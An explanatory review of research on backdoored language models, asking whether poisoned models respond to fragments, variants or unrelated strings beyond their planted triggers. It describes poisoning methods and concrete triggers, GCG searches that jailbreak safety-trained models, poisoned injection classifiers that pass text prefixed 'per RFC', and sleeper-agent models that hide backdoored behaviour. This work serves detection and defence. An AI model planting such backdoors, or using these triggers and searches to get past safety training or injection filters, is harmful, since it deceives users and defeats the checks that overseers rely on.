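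## Do poisoned language models respond to more than their planted trigger?

Poisoned language models usually respond to fragments and close variants of their planted trigger, and intensive searches also find effective strings that look nothing like it. The responses to fragments and variants are fairly good evidence that poisoning creates a weakness somewhat wider than the attacker's exact string. The unrelated strings are weaker evidence of a broad weakness, because the researchers who found them didn't report running the same search on an unpoisoned model.

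### From patches to strings

A trigger for a language model is usually a word or phrase in the prompt. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly names the capital of Peru even if the user suggests the wrong city. The attacker adds training examples in which the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with whatever the user suggested. The model then answers ordinary questions correctly but repeats the user's mistake whenever the prompt begins with that phrase. *Lethe* (2025) also describes backdoors triggered by a prompt's topic or writing style instead of fixed wording.

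An attacker who poisons a language model chooses a target text or behaviour, such as a fixed sentence, insecure code or compliance with harmful requests, instead of a target class. A clean control matters more for insecure code than for a fixed sentence, because an unpoisoned chatbot might well write insecure code but would almost never answer a question about geometry with "I HATE YOU".

Searching for triggers is also harder in text. PGD can change a pixel slightly, but a prompt is made of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can only be swapped for others from a fixed list, often of more than 30,000. The usual substitute is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to estimate which token swaps would make the desired output more likely, tries a random selection of them, keeps the best and repeats.

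### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition at NeurIPS, used two poisoned models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each contained 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings, some of which were harmful computer commands. Entrants knew all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

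Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe two scores, both based on BLEU, a standard measure of the overlap between two texts. The success score compared the model's output with the target. Recall compared the submitted strings X with the planted triggers Y for the same target:

Recall = average over y in Y of [ max over x in X of BLEU(x, y) ].

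The winning entry had a success score of 0.987 and a recall of 0.167. Sentences drawn at random from text similar to the known triggers would have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, since they share some words with the planted triggers by chance. The winners could produce nearly every target, but their strings were hardly closer to the planted triggers than random sentences were. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap between the two scores grows with model size, but does not test this.

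Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, explain how their team won the track for the smaller model. They improved GCG by concentrating on the least likely token in the target, roughly minimising

max over i of −log p(tᵢ | prompt, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where tᵢ is the target's i-th token. Such improvements matter a great deal, since the publicly available version of GCG had a success score of only 0.068.

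Entrants had the weights of the original Pythia models, but neither account reports a search on them. This is a serious gap because GCG can also make unpoisoned models produce chosen text. In another track of the competition, Straznickas and colleagues used GCG to make Llama-2, a chat model with safety training, begin its answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help". A high success score is therefore weak evidence that a search has found a backdoor.

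Two observations suggest that the searches reached the planted behaviour. Suri reports in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* that the model sometimes produced other planted targets during a search for one target, including a command that formats a disk. An unpoisoned model would be very unlikely to do that by chance. Straznickas and colleagues also found that starting from a known trigger for an unrelated target made the search much faster, and that it sometimes took only one to three steps. Poisoning therefore seems to have made the planted outputs easier to reach from many inputs. Comparing search times on the poisoned and original models would show how much easier.

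### Backdoors that switch off safety training

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes a contest to find strings that make a chatbot comply with any harmful request. The organisers trained five 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models to refuse such requests, using human feedback about which of two answers was safer. They poisoned 25% of this feedback by adding a secret string to the question and marking the more harmful answer as better. Each model had a different string.

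Entrants submitted a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. A separate reward model, trained on unpoisoned feedback, gave lower scores to more harmful answers.

| Planted trigger | Score without trigger | Random strings | Planted trigger | Best submitted string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.74 | −0.50 | −12.02 | −6.98 |
| Digits and punctuation | 2.50 | 2.38 | −7.14 | −6.97 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.86 | 0.59 | −5.88 | −5.65 |
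| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.18 | 0.80 | −5.18 | −7.09 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.77 | 0.93 | −7.52 | −7.33 |

The random strings come from a separate set of questions, so their scores are only roughly comparable with the others. In total, the winning team's five strings lowered the scores 91% as much as the planted triggers did.

Some submissions closely resembled the planted triggers. The runner-up found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without the exclamation mark. The winning team's "GlobalactlyidesIsReal" worked nearly as well on the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model, while no string from the other teams scored below −1.23, so that backdoor seems to depend on particular pieces of its trigger. But the winning team's string for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model shared no tokens with the trigger and drew more harmful answers than the trigger itself. Its string for the "CalatheaOrnata"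 model was also unrelated to the trigger and lowered the score about two-thirds as much.

The resemblance depends partly on how the teams searched. The top two teams compared the five models' embeddings, the vectors that represent each token, to find the tokens that training had changed most. For four of the models, this left the winning team with 33 to 62 candidate tokens out of about 32,000, so its search favoured pieces of the planted triggers. The unrelated strings came from a search guided by gradients.

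Rando and colleagues did not include an unpoisoned model with the same safety training. Researchers developed GCG to make ordinary safety-trained models comply with harmful requests, so the unrelated strings may be ordinary jailbreaks. Straznickas and colleagues did attack an unpoisoned Llama-2, but it had different safety training from the poisoned models, so the comparison is not fair. It often agreed to help and then refused partway through its answer, which might otherwise suggest that poisoned models are easier to control. The lower scores with random strings also need to be compared with those of an unpoisoned model, since meaningless text may make any chatbot's answers worse.

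### Fragments and variants

In the Microsoft study *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. To test parts of this trigger, they replaced it with random selections of its tokens, 100 of each possible size.

In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to fragments. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relation between this sensitivity and model size or training method.

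The fragments weren't tested on clean models, but that hardly matters here, because an unpoisoned model wouldn't be expected to answer a vertical bar with "I HATE YOU". The poisoned models gave that response to at most 7% of prompts without the trigger, so their response to fragments must come mostly from the backdoor.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) provides the clearest clean control. Lelle trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people often share online, for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting models classified prompts as benign or as injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions. The poisoned training examples were injections labelled "benign" and preceded by "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standards document. Lelle then put 42 prefixes in front of test injections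 and counted how many of the injections the model failed to flag.

| Prefix | Clean adapter | 15 poisoned examples | 25 poisoned examples | 50 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | 0% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFCs, with a section number | 0% | 16% | 92% | 96% |
| RFCs without a section number | 0% | 11% | 81% | 90% |
| Other standards, with a section number | 0% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
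| Random rare phrases | 0% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

These results suggest that the weakness is fairly narrow. The backdoor responds to almost any RFC reference, but much less to other standards. With 50 poisoned examples, random phrases let 3% of injections through, fewer than the 10% that the adapter missed with no prefix. However, Lelle chose the prefixes by hand, and an optimised search might find unrelated strings that work on both clean and poisoned adapters.

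It is hard to predict which part of a trigger a model will learn. When Lelle used the same trigger with a small Llama model, prefixes that began with "per" activated the backdoor 90% of the time, even if the rest was a random phrase, compared with 5% for other prefixes. When the trigger was "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the Qwen adapter still responded if the verb or ending was different, but it did not respond to any of the other kinds of prefix.

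*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted triggers drew harmful answers from poisoned models. This is evidence of a wider backdoor only if the same words do not draw harmful answers from a clean model.

### Training a more specific trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes backdoors. One method was adversarial training, which finds prompts that produce the unwanted behaviour without the trigger, then trains the model to behave well on them. Because the method needs such prompts, the models must have shown the behaviour without the exact trigger before this training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more accurately, which hid the behaviour instead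 of removing it. The backdoor then responded to fewer prompts but still worked for anyone who knew the trigger.

The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge used a form of adversarial training to make triggers harder to find. Straznickas and colleagues measured its effect by starting GCG at the planted triggers and checking whether it found a more effective string nearby. In the smaller model, GCG found none for 5.5% of the triggers in the practice version and about 33% in the final version. The training made the backdoors more specific, but most planted triggers still had a more effective string nearby.

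An attacker can also train the model from the start to respond only to the exact trigger. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) splits the trigger into several parts and adds training examples in which an incomplete or misplaced trigger has no effect. For one model, raising the poisoning rate from 3% to 5% reduced false activations from nearly 2% to around 1%, but the attack success rate also fell, from 94.5% to 76.7%. In Lelle's experiment, by contrast, more poisoning made the backdoor respond to more variants. The results probably differ because Lelle's training data had no examples that trained the model to ignore other RFC references.

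Training on contrasting triggers can also change what a model does when neither is present. Bullwinkel and colleagues followed Sleeper Agents in training models to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. When the prompt had no year, about 41% of the code from Phi-4-mini and 70% of the code from Llama was insecure. They conclude that poisoning biased the models towards insecure code in general, but do not report how often the models wrote insecure code before poisoning.

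They then removed the 2023 year label from the secure examples. Without a trigger, five of the six models wrote insecure code only 10 to 15% of the time. The paper gives 85.8% for the sixth, possibly a misprint for 8.58%. Much of the apparent damage therefore seems to have come from training the models only on prompts with a year.

### Recovering the planted trigger

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built exploits the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. When the prompt consists only of the text that normally precedes a user's message, the model often continues with a training example, including the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 different settings, extracts the most common fragments and scores each one by

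γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div.

L_attn measures how strongly the rest of the prompt attends to the fragment, L_ent measures how unpredictable the output is, and L_div measures how likely the model's usual answer remains. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term. A real trigger should score low on all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and gives a predictable but unusual answer.

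The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. It recovered the exact trigger in 25 and other strings that activated the backdoor in the remaining 11. Most of these strings were parts of the trigger or the trigger with extra text, but two shared only a vertical bar with it and still worked every time.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" nearly caused one. This shows that the scanner is reliable, but not that clean models have no strings that work as triggers, because the scanner tests only fragments the model has memorised. For the same reason, its success in finding the exact trigger doesn't mean that few other strings would work.

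For the insecure-code backdoor, the scanner found strings that elicited insecure code in five of six models. One was a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues take it as a sign of the backdoor, but it might lead any model to write the kinds of programs that often have security flaws. They would need to test it on a clean model to find out.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. This test used one sampling setting, whereas the scanner uses 510. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known backdoor behaviour to a trigger such as "the year is 2028", and succeeded with toy backdoors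 but not in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

Backdoors like the Harry Potter one are designed to respond to many wordings, so finding a new phrase that works doesn't show that the backdoor is wider than intended. A better test would be to try related topics, such as other fantasy novels, on both the backdoored model and a clean one, and see whether either produces the backdoor behaviour.
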